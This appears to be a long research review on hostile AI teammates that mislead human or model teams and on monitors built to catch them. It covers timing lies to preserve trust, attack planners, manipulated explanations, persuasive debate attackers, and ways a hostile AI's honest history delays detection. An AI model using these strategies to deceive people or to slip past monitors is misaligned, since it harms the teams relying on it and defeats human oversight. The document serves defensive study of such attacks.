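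Attacks on high-confidence tasks lowered the reliance fraction more than random attacks did (p = 0.031). The difference in trust, which the workers rated in a final survey, was marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the difference in the switch fraction was not significant. It made no detectable difference whether the AI's wrong answer was a random category or the one the AI scored as least similar to the image.

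Lu and colleagues write that timing "largely influences" trust and reliance. This is too strong, because the choice of tasks explained only about 2% of the variation in the reliance fraction. The switch fraction is a more direct measure of deferring to the AI, since the reliance fraction includes tasks in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. Every group was attacked, so the experiment can compare two ways of placing five errors but can't show how much five errors reduce reliance overall.

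The AI was right in all ten final tasks, so the reliance fraction for those tasks is also the worker's accuracy. Distrust therefore made people less accurate after the attacks had stopped. The trivia study could not show this harm, because its AI never became honest again.

This attack aims to destroy trust in a good AI, so conspicuous errors help it. The hostile trivia teammate depends on lasting trust, so it should avoid such errors and lie when nobody feels sure. Musaffar and colleagues suspected that an AI loses the most trust when it gets easy questions wrong, and the bird experiment gives this some support. Their attacker didn't take difficulty or confidence ratings into account, and one that did might keep its influence longer.

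Feedback could weaken this effect in the trivia game. Lu and colleagues don't mention telling the workers the right answers, so the workers had to judge the AI partly by whether it agreed with answers they felt sure about. The trivia students saw the correct answer after every round, so they could recognise a wrong answer from the AI even on a question they couldn't answer themselves.

### A planner that estimates hidden trust

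Lu and colleagues then designed a program that decides when to attack. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of several trust states that nobody can observe directly. The model includes the probability of moving from one trust state to another and the probability of accepting the AI's recommendation in each state. Both probabilities depend on whether the person feels confident about the task and whether an attack occurs.

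The program keeps a probability for each state and revises it after every decision. Suppose there are two states, and a person accepts 90% of recommendations in the high-trust state and 30% in the low-trust state. If the program starts with a probability of 50% for each state and she rejects a recommendation, the probability that she is in the high-trust state falls to 12.5%. The trivia attacker ignores the students' points, so it has no such way to detect that it has misjudged them.

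The attacker's utility is:

U = w_a N_accept + w_r N_reject − c N_attack

Here N_accept and N_reject are the numbers of recommendations the person accepts and rejects, N_attack is the number of attacks, w_a and w_r are what the attacker gains from each acceptance and rejection, and c is the penalty for an attack, such as the risk of exposure. Before each task, the program compares the expected utility of attacking with that of not attacking, including the effect on the next task, and chooses the higher. It plans only two tasks at a time because a full calculation grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

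In simulations, Lu and colleagues set w_a to 0 and w_r to 0.5 and varied the attack penalty c from 0 to 0.3. They compared the program with four alternatives: never attacking, attacking half the tasks at random, attacking whenever confidence was high, and always attacking. The program did about as well as always attacking when the penalty was low, and about as well as never attacking when it was high. At penalties in between, it did better than all four alternatives. However, the program has not been tested on live participants, and the first set of simulated people followed the same kind of hidden Markov model that the program uses.

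The utility function also counts some good decisions as damage. The attacker still gains 0.5 when a person correctly rejects a wrong answer. In a second set of simulations, the half of the people who were willing to rely on the AI accepted 90% of its unaltered answers on high-confidence tasks, but only 20% of the altered ones. One attack on such a task therefore raises the expected number of rejections by 0.7 and the attacker's utility by 0.35 before costs.

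In this second set, the chance of acceptance depended only on the type of person and the current task, not on anything that had happened before, so there was no trust to destroy. The program must have succeeded by choosing tasks and people for which a wrong answer would provoke a rejection. These results are therefore not evidence about manipulating trust over time.

### When should an attacker strike if trust can recover?

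*Position* analyses a simpler person, who follows the AI completely if reliance is above a threshold and otherwise ignores it. Leaving aside factors such as task risk, reliance changes after each task according to:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest performance

The number α, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly reliance changes. Unlike the tally formula for trust, this rule gives old results less and less weight, so a long honest record doesn't keep reliance on the AI high indefinitely.

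The paper compares different placements of one or two attacks, assuming that a single attack pushes reliance below the threshold. The table below applies the paper's formulas to ten tasks, using the error rates from its simulations (20% for the AI and 10% for the person). The table also assumes that an attacked answer is always wrong and that the person ignores the AI for three tasks after the early attack in the last row.

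| Attacked tasks | Expected errors in ten tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| First | 1.9 |
| Last | 2.8 |
| First two | 1.9 |
| Last two | 2.7 |
| First and last | 3.3 |

A second attack immediately after the first is wasted because the person has stopped listening to the AI. An attack on the first task even helps the person slightly, by driving them away from an AI that is less accurate than they are. The attacker's best plan with two attacks leaves time for trust to return in between. Similarly, *Position* reports that in its simulations more frequent attacks were not always more effective.

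These rankings would change if the AI were better than the person, as it was in the trivia study. Suppose the AI errs 25% of the time and the person 57%. If trust never returns, one attack on the first task leads to about 6.1 errors and one on the last leads to about 3.3, compared with 2.5 without any attack. Most of the damage from the early attack comes from the person no longer relying on a useful assistant, as may also have happened in the trivia study.

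The speed of forgetting also matters. In its simulations, *Position* sets α to 0.8 and the threshold to 0.7. If reliance starts at 1 and a wrong answer counts as a performance of 0, one lie lowers reliance to 0.8, and the person keeps following the AI. Two lies in a row lower it to 0.64, which is below the threshold. An otherwise perfect AI could tell one lie after every four correct answers without reliance falling below the threshold. This strategy depends on the person having a sharp threshold, and the paper tests its model only on simulated people.

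### Attacks through explanations

The trivia AI displayed only its answer, but most assistants can also give reasons. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, kept the AI's recommendations the same and manipulated only the explanations, which were scores for how strongly each feature counted towards a recommendation. For example, a person's education might count towards a prediction of high income.

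The experiment had four tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, judging whether a text was biased, and judging whether a text was toxic. Li and Yin recorded how 272 people responded to the AI's recommendations and explanations, and trained a small network for each task to predict their decisions. The networks' accuracy ranged from 65% to 79%. A search procedure then adjusted the feature scores in the explanations until the network predicted that a person would make the decision the attacker wanted. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation.

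The attacker wanted people to treat groups unequally, such as by judging men to have high incomes and women low ones. Li and Yin showed manipulated explanations to 310 people and ordinary explanations from two standard methods to 603. They compared error rates between groups, such as how often participants overestimated the income of low-earning women and of low-earning men. The manipulated explanations made false positive rates significantly more unequal in the income and reoffending tasks (p < 0.05), with weaker evidence in the toxicity task (p < 0.1). In the task on biased text, the manipulated explanations made false negative rates more unequal (p < 0.01).

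Participants who saw manipulated explanations found them just as transparent, useful and trustworthy as other participants found the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything abnormal. This is plausible, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and asking people whether something looked wrong would test this more directly. The same method can also help people. When Li and Yin used it to steer them toward decisions that were likely to be correct, the adjusted explanations improved accuracy in three of the four tasks.

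A hostile teammate that lies loses some influence with each wrong answer. An attacker that changes only the AI's explanations avoids this loss. The AI's answers and track record don't change, so feedback on its accuracy would not expose the attack.

An assistant could also use explanations to make its wrong answers more credible. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each. Every question came with an AI's answer and an explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

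The "nearly identical trust" in right and wrong answers reported in the abstract holds only for the roughly 65% of ratings that people attributed to the explanation, where wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right ones 4.59. Over all the questions, right answers scored 0.37 points higher (p < 0.001). Restricting the comparison in this way removes many of the cases in which people recognised an error. When participants relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

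Participants had the most trouble with difficult questions:

- On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones.
- On hard questions, wrong answers scored about 0.2 points higher than right ones.
- In biology, medicine and health, wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76. In mathematics and logic, the order was reversed, with 3.95 and 4.98.

The experiment doesn't show how much trust the persuasive wording added, because both conditions use the same styles of explanation and differ in whether the answer is right. To isolate the effect of the wording, Fan and colleagues would need to compare wrong answers explained persuasively with the same wrong answers given plainly.

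Combinations of styles that include citations or statistics and a neutral tone rank highest. But there are 126 possible combinations. If the experiment used them equally often, each received about 49 ratings for wrong answers and 16 for right ones, so some of the largest differences are probably due to chance.

Wrong answers had little lasting effect on trust. Whether the previous answer was right made almost no difference to the current rating, and trust fell by only 0.005 points per question. Trust fell steeply after long runs of "detected" attacks, but Fan and colleagues counted an attack as detected whenever someone rated a wrong answer from 1 to 3. The longest runs may therefore just come from people who gave low ratings throughout. In the procedure as described, participants don't learn which answers were right, so a hostile teammate in such a setting could lie far more often than the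 trivia attacker, whose every lie was revealed within the round.

### What changes when several people decide?

The basic method carries over. Musaffar and colleagues, Dezfouli and colleagues, and Li and Yin all trained a network on recorded behaviour and then used it successfully against new people. The advantage of lying on hard questions probably carries over too, since people in a team also struggle to check answers they know nothing about.

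**Discussion** makes it harder for the attacker to find a safe moment to lie. If a single person feels sure about half the questions, the attacker can lie about the other half. If three people each feel sure about half, independently of one another, all three are unsure about only one question in eight. In practice the share would be larger, because a hard question tends to be hard for everyone. The confident member also has to convince the others, and may be wrong. Discussion isn't reliable protection, since the communicating pairs studied by Kurvers and colleagues still followed a strategic adviser.

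With **several allocators**, the attacker has to make a compromise that it never faces with one person. Everyone sees the same answer, so a correct answer that would win back a wary member may waste a chance to mislead a trusting one. Planning also becomes harder. If each person can be in one of three trust states, a team of three has 27 possible combinations. But the attacker doesn't need to fool everyone, because it can do a lot of damage through one member who gives it most of her weight.

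In *Position*, a person who stops trusting the AI falls back on their own judgment, which has a fixed error rate. A team of human experts has to choose which member to trust instead, and a hostile AI can interfere with that choice by siding with one member against another. The experiments on single decision-makers can't test this tactic because it needs at least two people whose answers compete.

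None of these studies compared individuals and teams under the same attack. Researchers could show the same sequence of AI answers to individuals, to groups of three who can talk, and to groups of three who can't. Comparing individuals with the groups that can't talk would show the effect of having several allocators, and comparing the two kinds of group would show what discussion adds.

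## Are language models better than people at dividing influence under attack?

In the trivia game, language models divided influence about as well as people did, and the attack made their decisions worse too. Musaffar and colleagues replayed the recorded games to four models and had each assign the points, to test whether a model outside the team could divide influence sensibly and withstand the attack.

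### The replay test

For each round, the model received a record of who had been right in each earlier round, the option each member chose in the current round, and the students' chat. It did not receive the question, because the answers were probably in its training data. It divided 100 points among the three students and the AI, under the same scoring rule as the students. The sample prompt also includes one student's confidence before and after the chat, so the model apparently divided the points from each student's position in turn.

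The prompt included a warning that one or more teammates might be malicious and "might give a wrong answer consistently on purpose", and an instruction to give them no points. The warning didn't single out the AI, and it described a cruder attacker than the one in the game, which mixed wrong answers with right ones. But the models were still told to look for a liar, while Musaffar and colleagues don't report giving the students a similar warning, so the students had to think of that themselves. The students did have the advantage of having seen the question and knowing how much they knew about it. Researchers could measure the warning's effect by rerunning the models without it, which would need no new participants.

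The prompt's scoring example also contains a mistake. Players 1 and 3 are right and hold 25 and 20 points, so the score should be 45, but the example counts the points of players 1 and 2 and gives 55. The rule just before the example is correct, so the mistake may not have mattered, but it could have affected some models more than others.

A replay is possible because the attacker ignores the points, so it would have given the same answers however the model assigned them. But the attacker's designers fitted it to students' behaviour, and an attacker trained on a language model's allocations might do more damage. The replay therefore doesn't show how well these models would withstand an attack aimed at them.

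### How the models scored

| Model | Reasoning model? | Score over 25 rounds, compared with the human teams | p-value for the fall in the hostile rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | Slightly worse | below 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | Slightly worse | below 0.01 |
| o3-mini | Yes | Slightly worse | below 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Slightly better | below 0.01 |

Musaffar and colleagues don't report whether R1's small lead over the students is statistically significant. They conclude that language models can replicate the decision-making of a human team. The scores aren't enough to support that conclusion, because two very different allocations can earn the same score. Comparing the models' and students' points entry by entry would be a better test.

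A model can also do worse in the hostile rounds without having misplaced its points. The table below shows how three simple policies would do in the game, assuming as before that each student is right 43% of the time and that the AI's accuracy falls from 75% to 31%.

| Policy | Points per honest round | Points per hostile round | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points to each member | 51 | 40 | 11 |
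| All 100 points to the AI | 75 | 31 | 44 |
| All 100 points to a member who is right, if there is one | 95 | 80 | 15 |

Even the last policy, which is perfect, loses 15 points when the AI turns hostile. All three students are wrong in about a fifth of the rounds. The honest AI gave the right answer in three quarters of those rounds, but the hostile AI does not. Some of the fall in every model's score was therefore unavoidable.

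Musaffar and colleagues also varied the information they gave GPT-4o-mini. Adding the chat logs raised its score notably, but giving it the record of the whole game rather than only the last three rounds made little difference. They take the second result as a sign that language models, like people, favour recent events. However, a model that ignored the record and used only the chat and the current answers would produce the same result. Testing the model with no record would help to show which explanation is right.

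The chat probably helped because it shows who knows the answer and who is guessing, which the record of right and wrong answers doesn't. In the round about English counties, for example, one student admitted to choosing Hertfordshire only because the AI had. But the chat also contains the students' opinions of the AI. If they complain about it in round 15, the model can cut the AI's points without working out anything from its record. A model moderating a real team would also have the chat to help it, but could adopt the team's misplaced confidence from it.

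### Are reasoning models the most vulnerable?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the replay test, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, showed the largest falls between the honest and hostile rounds. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an attack introduces a small error at the start of the reasoning and that later steps magnify it, but they did not test this. One test would be to change a single entry in the record and see whether the reasoning models' points move more than the other models' points.

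They also offer the simpler explanation that the reasoning models had more to lose because they scored highest in the honest rounds. This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't fully account for o3-mini, which beat the students in the honest rounds and finished slightly behind them over the whole game. It must therefore have scored below them in the hostile rounds, and a higher starting point alone would only explain a fall to their level.

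Greater reliance on the AI would explain both halves of this pattern. The AI was probably the best player in most teams for the first ten rounds, so a model that gave it most of the influence would have done well until round 11 and badly afterwards. In the extreme case, giving the AI all the influence scored 24 points more than equal weights before the attack and 9 points fewer during it.

Bolder betting would also explain it. Suppose two models have the same beliefs about two options, and the option they favour is right 70% of the time in the honest rounds and 45% in the hostile ones. A model that puts all its points on the favourite averages 70 points per round in the honest rounds and 45 in the hostile ones. A model that splits its points 70–30 averages 58 and 48. The bolder model therefore does better before the attack and worse during it. The models were instructed to maximise the score,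 and reasoning models may have been more likely to work out that this means betting everything on one option. The models' allocations would show whether they relied more on the AI or simply made bolder bets, but the preprint reports only scores.

Comparing o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini is also a poor way to isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in other ways. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. One model first answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and another, the persuader, then argued for a wrong option. With reasoning switched on, the first model gave in less often. The average drop was 3.4 percentage points when it saw only the persuader's argument and 10.4 points when it also saw the persuader's reasoning.

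This is the opposite of what the magnified-error explanation predicts, but the task was different. A model that knows the question can use its reasoning to recheck the answer. In the replay test, models had no question to check, so they could reason only about the four members. Reasoning may therefore protect a model that can verify an answer but do little for one that has to judge members by reputation.

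Zhao and colleagues also found that longer arguments persuade models more, even when the extra text adds nothing. In one comparison, a persuader succeeded 46% of the time with its argument alone and 66% of the time with its reasoning attached. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length gave a 62% success rate, and repeating the conclusion over and over gave 71%. The AI in the trivia game was silent, so it couldn't use any of these methods.

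### What can one hostile member do to a team of models?

The four models in the replay test date from 2024 and early 2025, and an online summary of the conference paper by Musaffar and colleagues lists the same four. Nobody seems to have published a replay with 2026 models. Recent experiments have instead used teams made up entirely of language models, which answer the questions themselves, read one another's arguments and revise their answers.

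*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack closest in method to the one on the students. Three honest agents and one hostile agent debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The honest agents all ran Qwen3.5-9B. Ju's team first trained a small language model on logged debates to imitate the honest agents. They then trained the attacker against this imitation, much as Dezfouli and colleagues did with an imitation of people. In each round of a debate, the attacker drafted several messages and sent the one the imitation predicted would win the most support for a chosen wrong answer.

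| Hostile member | Accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained | 61.0% |
| Untrained, but choosing among drafts with the imitation | 55.2% |
| Trained, sending its first draft | 31.9% |
| Trained, and choosing among drafts | 25.4% |

The untrained member argued for the same wrong answers as the trained one, so, unlike in the trivia study, the effect of a skilled attack can be separated from that of a bad teammate. Skill accounts for about 36 of the 43.5 points lost. The trained attacker had learned to present false derivations, assert its answer confidently and claim that the group already agreed.

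Unlike the trivia AI, this attacker had no weight in the final decision, which was a majority vote of the honest agents alone. It could do harm only by changing their answers. Each debate was about a separate question, and the attacker argued for a wrong answer every time. It had no reputation to build or protect, so these results are evidence about persuasion, not about well-timed lies.

Training can also make the honest agents more resistant to attack. Ju and colleagues collected the agents' replies under attack and trained the agents to prefer replies that matched the answers they gave in the same debate without an attacker. Their accuracy under attack rose from 25.4% to 68.8%, while filters on incoming messages raised it to 46.1% at best. Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against the more resistant agents, so a retrained attacker might regain some of its effectiveness.

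### How much of the damage comes from losing an honest member?

As in the trivia study, the size of the harm depends on the baseline. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) held three-member debates on hard mathematics problems, in which two members always ran Llama-3.1-70B and only the third changed. The honest members' final accuracy was 42% when the third was another Llama and 71% when it was an honest gpt-oss-120b. With a hostile gpt-oss-120b, accuracy was 22%, which is 20 points below the first baseline and 49 points below the second.

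The team scored 20 points lower with the hostile member than with a third Llama, and 49 points lower than with the hostile member's honest counterpart. Losing the honest counterpart's help accounted for 29 of those 49 points. The effects were smaller when GPT-4.1 replaced Llama. In the first round, 74% of answer changes ended in a wrong answer in the uniform team, compared with 59% in the team with the honest counterpart and 76% in the team with the hostile member.

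The outsider also seemed to help when the team already contained a hostile Llama. At least one honest member ended up wrong on 31% of the problems that all the honest members had solved at first. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two honest Llamas, this fell to 6%. But the 6% includes gpt-oss-120b's own answers, so part of the improvement may come from its being harder to sway.

A team member can do harm without being hostile. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker but honest model to a debate can make the team's answers worse than they would have been without any discussion.

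### Do models give more weight to the better member?

Language models seem to be bad at dividing influence when they are free to organise themselves. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. If the best member gets 80% right and the team gets 70%, the shortfall is 12.5%. Telling the team who the expert was didn't eliminate the shortfall, because the models kept looking for a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. In earlier research, human teams that knew who their expert was matched the expert's performance.

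The same habit kept the damage minimal when Pappu and colleagues instructed one member to lower the team's performance. The policies in the earlier table show the same trade-off. Equal weights lose only 11 points to the attack, but while the AI is honest, they score 24 points less than trusting it.

Ju and colleagues found much larger losses in their debates, but an untrained attacker did little damage there too, so the two results are compatible. A model that has only been told to sabotage may be bad at it. Pappu and colleagues ran their sabotage test in teams without an expert, so it doesn't show what would happen if the saboteur had first earned a reputation as the best member.

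Two other experiments come closer to that question by varying what a model is told about its peers. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) introduced KAIROS, a multiple-choice quiz in which the experimenters control how reliable the peers are and how much reason the model has had to trust them. It concludes that making models more accurate is not enough to make them robust to social pressure. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often a model abandons a right answer to join a wrong majority, and compared the rate with the 32% found in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments on people. The peers' stated credentials mattered more than whether they belonged to the model's own group. A hostile member could exploit this by claiming expertise, which takes less time than earning trust through ten rounds of good answers.

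Language models' vulnerability varies with both the attacker and the target. In a second game, where agents had to agree on a position along a line, Ju and colleagues' attack was the strongest of those compared on four of six target models but had no effect on one, Gemma-3-12B. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested newer models at persuading, deceiving and coercing one another and found no clear leader in any of the three. Some models also refused to take part. Across three of the test environments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the coercion trials and 69% of the deception trials, but in only 13% of the persuasion trials.

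## Can a monitor recognise the hostile teammate from its behaviour?

A monitor is a separate system that watches the team's interaction and judges whether the AI teammate is hostile. It doesn't divide influence, as the language models in the replay test did. In their follow-up to the trivia study, Musaffar and colleagues gave language models records of the 25 games and asked whether the AI was malicious. Given ten rounds, the best models were right about four times in five, well above chance, but a simple count of the AI's wrong answers would probably do better.

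### What the monitors saw and how well they judged

The records contained the students' chat, the option each member chose, the points each student assigned and the difficulty of the question. They left out the question and the wording of the options, so the models had to rely on behaviour rather than subject knowledge. Each model labelled the AI either malicious or not.

For the ten-round test, Musaffar and colleagues took two samples from each team, its ten honest rounds and ten consecutive hostile rounds, for a total of 50. For the five-round test, they took two honest and two hostile stretches from each team, for a total of 100. Half the samples in each test were hostile, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

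| Rounds per sample | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2% |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, no written reasoning | 50.0% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, no written reasoning, fine-tuned | 82.6% |

The reported 95% interval for o3 over ten rounds is only 80.4% to 83.6%. With 50 samples, the margin of error for a new set of teams would be about 11 points either way, so the interval probably reflects how much the result varied when o3 judged the same samples repeatedly. The sample is therefore too small to distinguish o3's performance from GPT-4.1's, although o3 took over 3.5 times as long per prompt.

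Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task, raised GPT-4.1-mini from chance to the level of the best models. Musaffar and colleagues picked 50 of the 100 five-round samples at random for training and tested the model on the rest, so most of the teams in the test had probably also supplied training samples. This weakens the comparison, because the model may have learnt something about those particular teams.

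The single-round test does not have this problem. The training set was 50 rounds from three teams, and the test set was all 550 rounds from the other 22 teams. Each round was labelled by whether the AI attacked in it, so a hostile-phase round in which the AI answered correctly counted as normal. The tuned GPT-4.1-mini caught every attack and raised a false alarm in 17.8% of the other rounds. The untuned models flagged no rounds.

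### Why did the untuned models find nothing wrong?

Musaffar and colleagues call this tendency a benign bias. It was strongest in small models and with short records, and it persisted even though the prompt told the models to look for hostile behaviour. The researchers compare it to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, and suggest that the models may extend that habit to other machines.

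*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy, which is strategic agreement that models learn because users reward it, from truth bias, which is a default belief that others are honest. A monitor reading old records has nobody to please, so truth bias is a more convincing explanation than sycophancy.

Early language models had a strong truth bias. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, they judged 67% to 99% of messages truthful, compared with 59% to 64% for people. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, to two of the models that later served as monitors. GPT-4.1 called at least 93% of the reviews truthful under two of the prompts, while o3 called between 49.5% and 57.5% truthful under three prompts, close to the correct 50%.

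The monitors' failures on single rounds are better explained by the weakness of one wrong answer as evidence than by truth bias. If truth bias were the cause, o3 should have flagged at least some single rounds, and GPT-4.1 should have done much worse than o3 over ten, but neither happened. The prompt also stated that a normal AI is "sometimes wrong due to limitations" and that people can be too quick to distrust it. Suppose that one assistant in 100 is hostile, that a hostile one is wrong 69% of the time and that an honest one is wrong 25% of the time. After a single wrong answer, the probability that the assistant is hostile is still only 2.7%, so a monitor using these figures would be right to call every single round normal. After seven wrong answers in ten, the probability is about 47%.

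In the five-round test, GPT-4.1-mini called every sample benign, while o3 got 82.4% of the same kind of sample right, so the record contained evidence that the smaller model didn't use. The untuned GPT-4.1-mini wrote out its reasoning in the ten-round test but not in the five-round test, so its fall in accuracy from 69.4% to 50% could come from the missing reasoning as well as the shorter record. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made smaller models label more texts deceptive, while larger models kept their bias towards judging texts truthful.

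A model can easily be made more suspicious without becoming a better judge. When Barkett and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku that half the reviews were fake, the share of reviews it called truthful fell from 79.5% to 55.5%. It caught more of the fakes (50%, up from 33%) but recognised fewer of the genuine reviews (61%, down from 92%), and its overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning a monitor on a set of examples, half of them hostile, may likewise mainly change how readily it raises an alarm.

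Language models also tend to accept bad work when they judge other tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had them check feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. A monitor's accuracy should therefore be reported separately for honest and hostile AIs. On a test with equal numbers of each, 82% overall accuracy could mean that the monitor clears every honest AI and misses 36% of the hostile ones, or that it misjudges 18% of each group. For the longer records, Musaffar and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

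### Would counting wrong answers work as well?

The description of the detection study is inconsistent about whether the monitors saw the correct answers. It first lists the correct answer as part of each record, then states that the monitors could not see correct answers. The prompt in the appendix includes a "Correct Option" field for the round.

If the monitors did see it, a simple rule that flags every wrong answer by the AI could explain the single-round result. The 260 attacks leave 365 other rounds in the 25 games, and at 75% accuracy the AI should have made about 62 errors in the 250 honest rounds. If the 260 attacks include all the wrong answers in the hostile phase, the rule catches every attack and raises false alarms in about 62 of the 365 other rounds, or 17%, which is almost exactly what the tuned model achieved. If the 260 leave out rounds in which the AI went along with a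 team that was entirely wrong, the rule would do worse, with false alarms in roughly 37% of the other rounds.

The close match suggests that fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the AI's option was correct. Catching every attack would be much harder without the correct answers, because in a split round the monitor would first have to work out from the chat which student was right.

Musaffar and colleagues claim in their abstract that simple heuristics don't easily identify the attack, but the paper reports no results for a simple rule. A rough calculation suggests that one would be more accurate than o3, whether it used five rounds or ten. Suppose a rule calls the AI hostile if it gives at least five wrong answers in ten rounds. If errors are independent, the rule would flag an honest AI 8% of the time and an AI with a 69% error rate 95% of the time, making it about 93% accurate.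 With a cutoff of three wrong answers in five rounds, it would be about 86% accurate.

A language model would be a more useful monitor if it could work without the correct answers, since many real teams learn them late or never. Researchers could test whether it can by removing the correct answers from the input and rerunning the monitors.

### Why does a fixed number of alarms fail in long use?

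A false-alarm rate of 17.8% per round is too high for a monitor to act on every alarm. Musaffar and colleagues therefore count alarms and call the AI malicious once the count passes a threshold. They tried thresholds from 1 to 15, and a threshold of 3 gave the best accuracy, about 78%.

False alarms accumulate, however. If they are independent, their number in a game follows a binomial distribution. Over ten rounds, an honest AI has a 14% chance of triggering no alarms, 30% of one, 30% of two and 26% of three or more. Over 25 rounds, the chance of three or more rises to 85%. A higher threshold delays this problem but also lets a hostile AI do more damage before the monitor flags it. The last column below assumes that the monitor catches every attack, that the AI attacks in 69% of the hostile rounds, and that the alarm count starts from zero when the AI turns hostile.

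| Alarms needed | Honest AI flagged within 10 rounds | Within 25 rounds | Within 100 rounds | Average rounds to flag a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 85% | over 99% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 2% | 47% | over 99% | 7.2 |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 6% | over 99% | 11.5 |

Even a threshold of eight would flag almost every honest assistant that stays with a team for 100 rounds. The monitor would also flag far more honest assistants than hostile ones wherever hostile ones are rare. If one assistant in 100 is hostile, a threshold of three over ten rounds flags about 25 honest assistants along with the hostile one.

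The true figures for an honest AI may be worse. The 17.8% false-alarm rate is an average that includes correct answers in the hostile phase. If the tuned model in effect flags wrong answers, it rarely flags these correct ones, and its false alarms fall mostly in the honest rounds. An honest AI would then set off an alarm in about 25% of rounds, and three or more alarms in 47% of ten-round games and 97% of 25-round games. But according to the description, the count must "exceed" the threshold. If this means four alarms, the original figures of 26% and 85% fall to 9% and 67%.

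It is also doubtful that false alarms are independent from round to round. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding more language-model judges to a jury helps less than expected because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A monitor that misreads one team's style of joking may similarly misread it every round, so false alarms would cluster in some teams. With a correlation of 0.1 between rounds of the same team, the chance of three or more false alarms is 28% over ten rounds and 65% over 25. Clustering makes honest assistants somewhat less likely to be flagged in long games, but a threshold of three alarms would still flag too many of them.

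The reported peak in accuracy at a threshold of three is hard to explain. If each test team contributed ten honest rounds and fifteen hostile ones, a threshold of five should do better, because it would clear 98% of honest stretches and still catch nearly all hostile ones. Perhaps Musaffar and colleagues counted late detection as an error, but they don't explain how they calculated accuracy.

A better rule would use the rate of alarms instead of their number. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on language models that judge customer-service agents, adopts a standard correction for a judge with known error rates. Applied here, it estimates the share of rounds with attacks as

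(alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the tuned model's figures, an alarm rate of 17.8% implies no attacks, however long the game lasts, and a rate of 40% implies attacks in 0.222/0.822, or 27%, of the rounds.

Someone still has to decide when a high rate is more than bad luck, and the more often they check, the more likely they are to see a high rate by chance. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in a related task, detecting whether a language-model judge has changed its standards. A common rolling test, which repeatedly checks recent results without correcting for the repetition, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous checking raised false alarms in about 3%.

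The trivia monitor can run such a test by keeping a running score. The score starts at 1. Each alarm multiplies it by 0.693/0.178, or 3.9, because alarms are that much more common with a hostile AI. Each quiet round multiplies it by 0.307/0.822, or 0.37. If the monitor flags the AI as hostile only when the score reaches 20, the chance that it ever flags an honest AI is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the team works together. Three alarms are enough to reach 20 if they come in a row, but not if they are spread over 25 rounds.

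An honest past protects a hostile AI from this test, as it does with the tally formula for trust. After ten honest rounds with two false alarms, the score is about 0.006. If the AI then turns hostile, the score takes about 13 rounds to reach 20, compared with about five from a score of 1. The monitor could reset the score to 1 whenever it falls lower, but then the guarantee no longer holds. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that a guarantee for one test doesn't automatically cover a series of tests restarted at different times, and that the designer has to divide the permitted error among them. A monitor that discards older rounds and compares recent ones only with those slightly before them may also miss the change once both sets come from the hostile phase.

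*E-valuator* (2025) describes a way to set the threshold without assuming that rounds are independent. Here, the method would record the highest score in each of many honest games and choose a threshold that few of those scores exceed. The honest games would need to be as long as the games the monitor will watch, but the trivia study has only ten honest rounds per team.

### Did the monitors recognise hostility or just a late round?

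Because every AI turned hostile after round 10, a monitor could score well just by recognising late rounds, for example from complaints about the AI in the chat. A fine-tuned model can learn such cues from its training examples; an untuned model can't, but it can still read the complaints. It would then be repeating the students' suspicions, which would be little help to a team that hadn't noticed anything.

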